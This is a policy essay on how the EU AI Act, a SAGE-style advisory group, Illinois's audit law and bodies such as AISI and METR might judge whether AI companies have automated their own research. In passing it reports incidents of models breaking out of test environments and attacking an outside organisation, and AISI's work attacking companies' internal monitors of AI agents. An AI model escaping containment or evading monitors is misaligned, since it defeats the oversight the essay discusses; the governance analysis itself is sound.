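### Why automation is harder to count than operations

The compute presumption works because an operation is the same at every company. An official can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, then compare the result with purchase records or electricity use. AI research automation has no such unit. Even OpenAI's agent-day changes in meaning as agents get faster. If a new model does the same work in half the time, the count of agent-days falls by half, even though people are doing no more of the research.

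A law on research automation could still borrow the EU's presumption. In the AI Act, the number of training operations only determines who has to make the argument about whether a model belongs in the class. Suppose a law presumed that a company had automated its research once agents did more than 80% of all research working hours. OpenAI, at roughly 85% by its own figures, would be above that threshold. It would then have to show why the presumption was wrong in its case, perhaps with evidence that people still choose every experiment or that a shortage of chips limits the pace of research.

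This would also change what a close result means. A regulator that had to prove Anthropic had doubled its pace would struggle with METR's estimate of 1.97. Under a presumption, the company would have to prove that it hadn't, and the same uncertainty would count against it. Companies would object, and lawmakers would need a good reason for treating the chosen figure as a warning sign. They had a good reason for compute, because models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. The link between agent-hours and the pace of research is much less settled.

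Such a figure would also be hard to keep up to date. The Commission can revise the compute threshold by delegated act, but the Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object, and they can extend that by three more. The share of research that AI leads at Anthropic rose 25 percentage points in five months. A threshold that looked demanding when officials drafted it could be out of date by the time it applied.

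The Commission could use part of the existing Annex XIII criteria, because the item on capability tests covers a model's autonomy, how far it can scale and the tools it can use. It could rely on evidence that an agent finishes research tasks lasting several hours without help, or that thousands of copies can work on a project at once. This evidence would be relevant to company thresholds based on what a model can do alone, such as Anthropic's test of whether a model could stand in for all of its research staff. It would be of little use for thresholds based on the pace of progress, since Annex XIII describes a single model and pace depends on a company's staff, chips and models together.

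Even with good evidence of autonomy, a designation would only place the model in the systemic-risk class, without any specific finding about research. A model that can run a research programme would almost certainly be in that class already, because developers train the strongest models with far more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act has no higher class, so designating the model for its research skills would change nothing.

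The more promising route is an alert about a concrete risk. The panel could warn that a company's use of a model to build its successor posed a risk at EU level. The AI Office could then demand records, evaluate the model and, if the concern held up, order the company to reduce the risk. There is some support for this in the Act's preamble, which mentions models "training other models" among the risks that deserve attention. The code of practice, a set of detailed commitments that most of the relevant developers have signed, also includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider. The order would be binding, but its legal basis would be a risk that the panel had to specify. Faster research alone probably wouldn't be enough, but the case would be much stronger if a company's staff could no longer check what its agents were doing.

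At its meeting on 23 November, the panel discussed its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Research automation wasn't a separate topic, though loss of control is closely related.

### Models that stay inside the company

A model that a company uses only for its own research may be outside the Act. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

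This limit results from how the EU regulates foreign companies. The Commons committee noted that firms based in the US and China develop most of the strongest models, beyond the UK's legal reach. The EU has the same problem, and deals with it by imposing obligations on companies that sell in its market, including American ones. But it has much less leverage over a company that uses a model only internally, because the company isn't selling that model.

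The boundary isn't completely clear. A developer has to notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission learns early about models headed for release. The preamble also says that the duties don't apply to a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Suppose an unreleased model writes most of the code for the next model that a company sells. The company would call this internal research, but the Commission could reply that the work was essential to the product, because the company couldn't have built it in the same way without the unreleased model. Both readings are arguable, and no court has yet had to choose between them.

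The escape incidents raise a similar doubt. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has prompted questions about whether the Act covers models that break out of a test environment. If it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that has attacked an outside organisation, applying the Act to one that stays inside and writes training code will be harder still.

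AISI has sometimes gained more access by asking companies for it. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, AISI was the only non-American body it allowed to assess the model's safety, according to CEPA, and AISI published its evaluation within a week. A regulator whose powers begin when a model reaches the market might have had no right to see the model. A UK law meant to support findings on research automation would therefore have to cover internal use explicitly, because the EU's definition would leave out the models that matter most.

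The AI Office is now looking at what closer access would involve, and on 27 November it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation. In this kind of evaluation, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether this should include internal-only models, logs of internal use, monitoring systems and advance notice of new training methods. Such access would show how much of the research was being done by AI agents and how closely people supervised them. The call also asks on what grounds a developer might redact an evaluator's report, and whether the published version should state if the redactions affect the conclusions.

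## The view that the institutes should warn ministers, not certify

Legal powers would give an official body better evidence, but they wouldn't settle who should announce that AI research has been automated. The announcement could move share prices and strain relations with Washington, and it would put the government under pressure to act against companies mostly based abroad. People who favour an advisory role think unelected experts shouldn't make a decision with those consequences. They want AISI to tell ministers what it sees and how sure it is, and ministers to decide what to announce and answer to Parliament for it.

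An adviser can also speak earlier than a regulator. If AISI warned ministers whenever it saw a 60% chance that a company had crossed a threshold, it would expect to be wrong four times in ten. Ministers could accept that, since a false alarm would only lead to some meetings and unneeded preparation. A regulator that made binding findings on the same odds would rightly keep losing in court.

Few people, if any, appear to have set out a full version of this model for AI research automation. The Tony Blair Institute comes close when it argues that AISI should stay a trusted technical body and not become a regulator. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023), Stuart Wainwright, a former director of the Government Office for Science, named AI as a subject on which that office might have to advise Downing Street. The office also runs the Scientific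 Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the best-known British example of experts who advise in a crisis and leave decisions to ministers.

### How SAGE works

SAGE is a group of scientists that the government assembles for a particular emergency and stands down afterwards. It advised on the 2010 volcanic ash cloud, the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Salisbury poisonings and Covid. The Cabinet Office's *SAGE Guidance* (2024) describes the procedure.

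Only COBR, the government's emergency committee, can formally activate SAGE. The Prime Minister's Office decides whether to convene COBR, after consulting the Cabinet Office and the department that leads on the risk. But the Government Chief Scientific Adviser can call a "precautionary SAGE" before COBR meets if a risk is imminent or getting worse. Patrick Vallance, then in the post, did so on 22 January 2020, according to the public inquiry's report on political decision-making in the pandemic (Hallett 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*).

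The Chief Scientific Adviser usually chairs SAGE meetings, and in a health emergency the Chief Medical Officer may co-chair. SAGE has no standing members. Officials work out the likely participants in advance for risks that the government has planned for, but have to find people quickly in an unexpected emergency. They are supposed to choose "the most appropriate, rather than the most accessible experts", from a wide range of fields, inside and outside government. Civil servants from the departments can attend as observers, who can ask questions but don't join the debate.

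SAGE's subgroups do much of its detailed work. During Covid, modelling teams from several universities met in a subgroup called SPI-M-O, challenged each other's results and passed their conclusions up to SAGE. At least one member of each subgroup should attend the relevant SAGE meetings to carry information both ways. An existing advisory body can become a subgroup, or stay outside and keep in touch if its independence matters, and AISI could do either.

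After each meeting the secretariat drafts minutes for the chairs to approve. The minutes set out a consensus, which Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, described as a central view of the science, with the range of opinion around it where necessary. Under the guidance, SAGE's advice should include how many experts agree, what the others dispute and why nobody can be more certain. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling subgroup, estimated that reaching a consensus delayed the advice by two days at most.

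The Chief Scientific Adviser then takes the advice to ministers in COBR, and has to explain the full range of SAGE's views, including those outside the adviser's own speciality. SAGE can also send papers that compare options. Ministers receive legal, economic and intelligence advice by other routes, and weigh it all together.

The secretariat publishes minutes and papers "as and when appropriate", and may remove material on grounds such as national security. If the subject is sensitive enough, the Government Office for Science can set up a subgroup of people with security clearance and publish nothing from it.

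### What the Covid Inquiry found

The government designed SAGE for short emergencies, but it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Hallett, who chaired the inquiry, concluded that SAGE had given high-quality advice under intense pressure and didn't need fundamental change. SAGE's weaknesses would still matter a lot for a group that judged AI.

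The early participants came from a small circle. Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list with the secretariat, and it included people who had modelled earlier epidemics such as Ebola. Vallance admitted a tendency to appoint experts who were already "known". Modellers from two London institutions dominated SPI-M-O, and one participant thought this made its advice less robust. Whitty replied that if every possible group had sent a representative, the scientists present would have had less chance to challenge each other. But experts with similar backgrounds can all be wrong in the same direction. The BBC reported that key advisers admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading and overestimating their ability to control it.

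SAGE's minutes left out some of the doubt. The group attached confidence ratings to its conclusions only occasionally, and Whitty wished it had done so from the beginning. It also left out minority opinions, and Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling subgroup, thought this would push ministers towards a narrow set of options. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a Deputy Chief Medical Officer, gave the best defence. He argued that if advisers had given the Prime Minister several competing opinions, he would have asked which one to listen to, and the decision would have rested on one person's view. Hallett largely agreed, but wants future minutes to state the group's confidence and explain where the uncertainty comes from.

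Ministers blurred the line between advice and decisions. They used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The phrase suggested that scientists had settled questions about jobs, schools and civil liberties that were for ministers to decide. Alex Thomas, an expert witness, called it a "shield" for unpopular decisions. Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, saw no problem with it because politicians considered the advice and then decided.

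The confusion affected the advisers too. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said his subgroup was slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because it wasn't clear to him that politicians would accept anything so radical. This is the most worrying part of the record for anyone who wants AISI to be an adviser, because the modellers delayed the work without anyone telling them to.

The government didn't name SAGE's participants until early May 2020, after press reports that Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's adviser, had been attending. It began publishing the minutes only on 29 May, two months into the first lockdown. But openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told* reported Wainwright's evidence that publication had led to more abuse, and that some members needed counselling and security advice.

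A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defended the whole SAGE arrangement, arguing that nobody had offered a convincing alternative and that critics often misunderstood its job. In its reply to Hallett's report, the UK government (2026) promised to improve how it selects experts and to update its register of them during the year. It also promised guidance by 2027 on when to compensate private companies and other employers whose staff give a lot of time to SAGE.

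The government changed its position less on publication. Hallett had asked for advice to be released routinely at the earliest opportunity, with exceptions for matters such as security and commercial confidentiality. The government kept the words "as and when appropriate" and left itself room to withhold advice that might cause harm if released. The guidance has changed little since Covid. According to the notice published with the December 2024 edition of the Cabinet Office's *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) Guidance* (2024), that edition was "not a substantive update", and a full review would wait until the relevant parts of the Inquiry had finished.

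### A warning about AI research, step by step

Suppose that in February 2027 AISI's staff suspect a frontier developer has doubled its pace of progress, and so passed a threshold like Anthropic's. No disaster has occurred, so No 10 has no obvious reason to convene COBR. AISI's directors take their evidence to the Chief Scientific Adviser, who calls a precautionary SAGE and chairs it. The participants include AISI staff, academics who study AI progress, evaluators from METR, a specialist in AI chips and an economist who has measured research productivity.

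One subgroup looks at how closely people supervise the company's agents. Another estimates that progress is 2.2 times the old rate, with a standard error of 0.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true figure has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 1.7 and 2.7, and about a 66% chance of being above two.

British intelligence analysts use a standard scale, the probability yardstick, to put such figures into words. "A realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50%, "likely" or "probable" means 55 to 75%, and "highly likely" means 80 to 90%. Analysts rate their confidence separately, as low, moderate or high, depending on how good the evidence is. SAGE's warning might therefore read:

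> It is likely that a frontier developer has crossed the threshold at which AI capabilities advance at twice their earlier rate. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, which relies on the company's internal records and on AISI's tests of its models. Most participants agree, but some think that additional computing power explains most of the speed-up. We could be more certain if the company showed us how it divided its computing power between projects over the past year.

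Small changes in the estimate can change the warning's wording. If the subgroup had estimated 1.97, METR's August figure for Anthropic, with the same standard error, the probability would have been about 48% and the warning would have said "a realistic possibility". A busy minister might take the two phrases to mean "yes" and "perhaps", although the estimates behind them differ by less than half a standard error.

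No 10 now convenes COBR, and the Chief Scientific Adviser presents the warning. Ministers ask whether the warning obliges them to act, and it does not. The Foreign Office wants to talk to Washington before the news gets out. The Treasury worries about the markets. The Prime Minister could announce the conclusion, ask the company for the missing records or wait a month for a better estimate, and would have to defend any of these choices in the Commons.

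Ministers also have to understand what they are told. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Much of the evidence on AI progress is expressed as doubling times, including AISI's own trend for hacking tasks.

Some weeks later the secretariat prepares the minutes for release. The company objects that the figures on its computing power are commercially sensitive, so officials take them out. The public can read "likely" and "moderate confidence", but outside experts have no evidence to check either judgement against. Hallett's stricter publication rule wouldn't help, because it allows an exception for commercial confidentiality.

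### What is different about AI

SAGE was short of data in early 2020, but much of what it needed came from public bodies, such as Public Health England and the Office for National Statistics, whose specialists helped at its meetings. An advisory group on AI would depend on AI companies' goodwill for data, as AISI does now. Companies might cooperate a little more with such a group, since a private warning threatens them less than a public verdict.

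Many of the people who know most about automated research are employed by frontier developers, own shares in them or may want a job there. Excluding them would leave the group without people who had watched the agents at work, but including them would let companies help to judge themselves. The scope of an internal review of SAGE included conflicts of interest, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). SAGE's division between participants and observers suggests a way round the problem. Company researchers could explain their figures and answer questions, then leave before the group reached its view.

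Timing is harder. The Government Office for Science's *Pandemic Influenza Guidance Note* (2023) calls a flu pandemic a "rising tide" incident without the usual "golden hour", the short period after a sudden disaster when early action counts most. A pandemic still produces hospital admissions and deaths that eventually nobody can ignore, but AI took over a growing share of Anthropic's research during 2026 without any comparable signal. SAGE also stands down when an emergency ends, and research automation may never end in that way.

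A standing committee that met every few months would suit the problem better than SAGE itself. Such bodies are common, and the Institute for Government counts more than 70 scientific advisory committees and councils across government. Ministers could set the threshold in advance, because how much automation ought to alarm a government is partly a political question. The committee would then judge whether anyone had crossed it. Ministers would find it harder to claim that they were following the science, since they would have set the threshold themselves.

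So far, advice on AI has depended heavily on individuals. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, so AISI's findings could reach Downing Street through someone who had helped build the institute. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she stepped back from both full-time roles for personal reasons and became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The government said it would appoint a new Adviser on AI in due course.

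A trusted adviser can reach a Prime Minister almost immediately, as the directors' letter in November perhaps couldn't. But a conversation doesn't come with minutes, a record of who disagreed or any rule about publication. Hallett found a related problem in Northern Ireland, where the Chief Medical Officer advised ministers while also holding policy responsibilities in the health department. He told the inquiry it was like trying to wear "two hats", and Hallett recommended making the job an independent advisory post. AISI has a similar difficulty because it belongs to a department that also promotes investment in AI, and other ministers may wonder whether its advice reflects that department's interests.

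### When ministers have to follow the advice

Ministers can ignore a warning, or keep it to themselves. A law can limit this without turning advisers into a regulator, as it does for the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), the independent experts who advise on vaccines. Under the Health Protection (Vaccination) Regulations 2009, the Health Secretary must arrange for some JCVI recommendations to take effect in England, as far as is reasonably practicable. This duty applies only if the Health Secretary asked for the recommendation, it concerns a national vaccination programme, and it rests on an assessment that shows the programme to be cost-effective. It doesn't cover vaccines for travel or for particular jobs.

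The advice can still be slow to take effect. In March 2014 the committee recommended a meningitis B vaccine for babies, provided the government could buy it at a cost-effective price. Negotiations with the manufacturer took about a year, and the programme began in September 2015.

The committee also stays within its remit. In September 2021 it declined to recommend Covid vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15, because the health benefits were only slightly greater than the known risks. It added that the effect on schooling was outside its remit. Ministers then asked the UK's four chief medical officers to consider the wider effects, and they advised offering the vaccine.

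A similar law for AI would put the duty on a minister, not a company. Parliament could, for example, require the Technology Secretary to publish a response within 30 days of an expert committee judging it "likely" that a developer had crossed the threshold. It could also require the minister to demand the company's records. Either way, the duty would depend on whether the committee used the word "likely". It would apply at an estimate of 2.2 but not at 1.97, so the committee could expect lobbying over the difference.

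Ministers can be required to act on JCVI's advice because it has an accepted test, the health gained for the money spent, and usually a large body of trial data to apply it to. There is no accepted test for AI research automation, and the companies hold most of the data. Until that changes, a duty to respond publicly would be safer than a duty to act, because a minister who thought the committee was wrong could say so and give reasons.

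## The view that government institutes are the wrong body

Even if ministers had a duty to respond, an official committee would first have to make a judgement. Some people don't want officials to make that judgement, for different reasons. One group trusts the companies to rate themselves, and another prefers private evaluators. A third fears that any official threshold would turn into a licence. A fourth values AISI as a technical partner to the companies and thinks that issuing verdicts would damage that relationship.

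### Developers rating themselves

To judge whether AI has sped up a company's research, an examiner needs to know how the company divides its chips between projects, which experiments failed, and what its unreleased models can do. Only the company has all this information, and it changes quickly. In early September 2026 OpenAI's agents did about three days of work for each day its researchers worked, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. By late November, on what looks like the same measure, the figure was nearly six. An examiner who collected figures in September and reported in December would have published about half the current number.

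*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes a legal version of this approach. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. This is a qualified endorsement of self-rating, and the report adds that California will still need a response to recursive self-improvement. One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic and a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI, which suggests that experts without ties to the companies are hard to find.

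Self-rating is already normal among AI companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve of the twenty companies that had promised a safety policy had published one.

OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the models' tests and safeguards, the company rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the lower of its two thresholds, and put Sol below that level.

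The rating obliged OpenAI to do fairly little. Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High rating for self-improvement mainly requires strong security controls to prevent theft of the model, and doesn't require the company to slow its research. A Critical rating would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. The company reported that it had given both models its strongest safeguards so far and tightened internal security against misuse by people and unauthorised behaviour by the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of the system card, gave OpenAI credit for admitting the rating. He called the extra monitoring and alignment checks "not nothing", but didn't expect them to be enough in a case where it mattered most.

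OpenAI called Astra the first model it had released externally that met the High threshold, so an internal model may have met it earlier. The rating doesn't show when the company's own researchers first had such a model, which is the date that matters for research automation.

The obvious objection is that a company has a stake in its own rating. OpenAI did report accepting a delay in September 2026, when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and paused a large training run until new safety requirements were in place. But when it revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The press report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) also cited a Financial Times story that OpenAI had given testers less than a week to check a major model. OpenAI disputed that it was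 compromising on safety.

A Critical rating for self-improvement would test OpenAI's honesty more than the one for cybersecurity. The company's first stated goal is to build an automated AI researcher. If it succeeded, its own framework would require it to stop just as it achieved its main aim, while rivals carried on. OpenAI's employees would decide whether the model had reached Critical.

Some insiders at AI companies want more than self-rating. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and Kahn reports that he hopes for a slowdown. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally the documents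 would be safety cases like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, which set out the full argument and evidence about a system's risks. OpenAI conceded that it couldn't yet make them as rigorous for AI. Even so, an outsider could check a written argument for mistakes, which is hard to do with a bare rating.

### METR and the Illinois auditors

METR is the best-known outside checker. It sees internal data only when companies agree to share it, as Anthropic did when it let METR read its unredacted August risk report. METR relies on donations, including a grant through the philanthropic Audacious Project. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though some have given it free access and computing credits for the tests. It therefore has less to lose than a commercial auditor if a company dislikes the result.

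What METR may publish depends on its agreement with the developer. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. It said it had not agreed to such approval for any other report on its website. Confidential material can limit a report even without a right of approval, as the redactions that Anthropic defended to Byrne's committee show.

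METR and AISI can therefore both lose access if a company changes its mind. Replacing AISI with METR would not reduce that risk, and it would give up AISI's accountability to Parliament and its ability to use national security information, which AISI listed in 2024 among the benefits of state-backed evaluators.

Some outsiders don't need companies' consent because they judge what the companies disclose. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But the index grades safety practices, and nobody could calculate a figure like METR's 1.97 from public documents.

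Illinois has tried to solve the consent problem by law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to the law firm Cooley's guide, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), most of the significant duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, from 1 January 2028, hire an independent third party to audit them every year. Companies that qualify later get 90 days before the audit duty starts (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

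The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page describes two features that would help with research automation. The Act requires the frameworks to cover risks from internal use, which the EU's rules may miss, and sets rules on what auditors can see and what happens to their results. Companies that redact their published documents must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

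But the auditor checks compliance with the Act's framework requirements, and the company writes the framework. Suppose a company promises extra controls once AI has doubled its pace of progress, and estimates in early 2028 that the pace has risen by a factor of 1.9. The auditor can check whether the company used the method it had described and applied the right controls. The Act doesn't clearly make it the auditor's job to judge whether doubling was a sensible threshold. The company could also raise the threshold from doubling to tripling, though it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The auditor would then probably check against the new threshold.

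The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue, while the EU's rules allow fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act.

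There may also be too few auditors. The Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0, but Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that the CCIA, a technology trade group, objects that no credible independent audit industry exists yet. A trade group has reasons to oppose audits, but the point is fair. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar problem in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, which includes requirements such as third-party audits but leaves out earlier steps they depend on. For research automation, one such step would be agreeing on a way to measure it. Auditors would otherwise have no equivalent of the accounting standards that financial auditors use to check a company's books.

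Private bodies also lack public authority. METR can publish an estimate of 2.1, but no law requires a company or minister to treat it as official. A legislature could pass such a law. RAND's comparison of ways to enforce AI security standards includes an industry-led consortium that certifies firms. Such a consortium would know the companies well, but its members would share an interest in setting a threshold that none of them had reached.

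### The fear of a licence by another name

The main argument against any official threshold is that once a government announces one, companies will need its permission to cross it and their foreign competitors won't. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how harmful a European-style system of prior government approval would be to America's chances in the AI race. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had himself suggested to the Senate that an agency should license the most capable models.

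*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, favors industry self-regulation. It discusses a voluntary document on AI companies' responsibilities, which the White House and several leading AI companies released in October 2026. Londono calls the document "in many ways a positive step" because it could lead to a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic made a similar case in Europe. They argued that industry practices change quickly enough to keep up with the risks and, if developed alongside government oversight, could prevent a "race to the bottom".

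The fear has some basis. In July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that people still doubted whether the American review of new models was truly voluntary. A company that refuses a voluntary review still has to deal with the same government on contracts and exports.

How much a delay hurts a company depends on how far ahead it is. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If crossing a threshold led to a 30-day review, a company with a lead of four to seven months would lose between a seventh and a quarter of it by waiting. If AI had doubled the company's pace of research, it would lose as much progress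 in those 30 days as it used to make in 60. A threshold based on pace would therefore set back the companies that had automated the most by the largest amount.

This is a good argument against a binding finding that stops a training run, but a much weaker one against a published declaration, which delays nobody. Governments can also set official thresholds without licensing. In Illinois, a company above the thresholds has to publish a report when it releases a new model, but doesn't need approval first. People who fear licensing could reply that a declaration would create pressure for it, because politicians would find it hard to do nothing after an official body announced that AI was running the research. That is possible, but an announcement by METR or OpenAI would also create pressure.

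The British version of the argument is different, because Britain has few frontier developers of its own to slow down. On 6 December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that American and Chinese companies do most of the frontier work and that Britain could lose access to their technology if it made rules alone. A company could respond to a demanding UK law by releasing its models in Britain late, or not at all. That would be a reason for AISI to avoid compulsory tests, but not a reason to avoid publishing a judgement based on what companies already share.

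### Keeping AISI as a partner

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has described a role for itself well short of a judge's. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, AISI states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort on best practice, which might later inform formal standards. The paper followed Burnham's promise at the United Nations in September to work towards principles for developing the most capable systems securely and transparently. AISI acted because AI had progressed faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and those risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a system. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the paper as guidance on gaps that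 appear during training and testing. Research automation happens in the same period, so AISI is already working on the right part of the process.

This cooperation gets AISI evidence that a regulator might struggle to obtain. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors, the systems that watch what AI agents do inside the company. In the previous eight months it had deepened its research agreement with Google DeepMind and started a partnership with Microsoft. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AI safety nonprofits around the world use its testing tools. A company would have to think harder before letting AISI look for holes in its monitors if the same staff might later announce that the company's people had lost track of the research.

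Cooperation hasn't protected AISI's access, though. AISI had issued no verdict on anyone's research, sought no powers over the companies and had good relations with them, but its access was still interrupted in September, when the White House wanted American agencies to go first.

AISI's October statement that it doesn't want to mandate requirements rules out binding findings, but AISI could still publish a declaration that requires nothing. Seven weeks after the paper, AISI's directors told the Prime Minister in a public letter that AI could outpace human control, which is already more outspoken than a purely technical partner would be.

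As a partner, AISI might help most by writing the rules for measurement. It could agree with companies on how to count an hour of agent work and how to estimate the progress they would have made without AI. Each company would then rate itself by the same method, and METR or an Illinois auditor could check the arithmetic. This would work until a company and its checker disagreed about a result close to the threshold, as METR's 1.97 was. Someone would then have to settle the dispute, and AISI couldn't if it had promised the companies never to issue verdicts.

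## Whether UK and US law lets the institutes issue binding findings

Neither institute could legally settle such a dispute today, because no UK or US statute requires a company to do anything when AISI or CAISI declares that a threshold has been crossed. Both governments have legal powers over AI companies, mostly written for cyber security or exports. An institute's finding could matter a good deal if the officials with those powers acted on it.

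### A team inside a department

AISI has no statute of its own. In law it is a group of civil servants, and since the case of *Carltona* (1943) English courts have treated what civil servants do in their minister's name as the minister's own act. AISI therefore has its minister's powers and no others. Ministers, like private people, can hire experts, sign contracts and publish reports without an Act of Parliament, and AISI relies on that freedom for its testing agreements and publications.

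Without an Act of Parliament, AISI can't compel anyone to cooperate. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), judges held that a Secretary of State's warrant gave the king's messengers no right to search a writer's house and take his papers, because no law allowed it. An AISI official who brought a laboratory a letter from the AI minister asking for its AI agents' logs would be in much the same position, and the company could refuse without being punished by a court.

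The same goes for a declaration. If AISI announced that a developer had doubled its pace of progress, the developer could dispute the announcement or ignore it and carry on training. The developer might ask a judge to review AISI's conduct, for instance if AISI had acted unfairly or broken a promise of confidentiality, but the judge would have no order to cancel.

The policy paper that founded AISI rules out regulating companies or calling any system safe, but these limits aren't law either. Rishi Sunak's government presented the paper to Parliament, and a minister could replace it with another. Declaring that a company had automated its research wouldn't breach the limits anyway. A finding that a company hadn't done so would come closer to a breach, because the company could present it as evidence that its systems are safe.

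Ministers could also move, rename or close AISI without asking Parliament. In late November, the web page carrying AISI's letter to the Prime Minister still placed the institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But by September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, belonged to the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the address on a letter from the Commons science committee (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). It isn't clear which department AISI now belongs to. That matters little for a body that only advises, but a company subject to a binding finding would need to know whose decision it was appealing.

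### What British ministers have proposed

Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. In August he still defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a statutory version, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The article also notes that a law would have to specify whether the test covers a model on its own or an agent with its tools, passwords and permissions. A test for research automation would have to cover the agent, because a model with no access to a company's chips can't run the company's experiments.

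Some MPs wanted to go much further and ban the development of superintelligent AI. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Alex Sobel was due to present on 8 September, would do this as a first step towards international rules. The government said a ban isn't the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Four days earlier, Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, had reported that ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. A ban would require someone to decide which research counts as building superintelligence, which is at least as hard as deciding whether AI has automated a company's research.

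*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that by October was presenting itself as a leader on AI rules while struggling to agree how far they should go. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until the state hired inspectors, at first only four. AISI has the opposite problem, with more than a hundred technical experts and no law for them to enforce.

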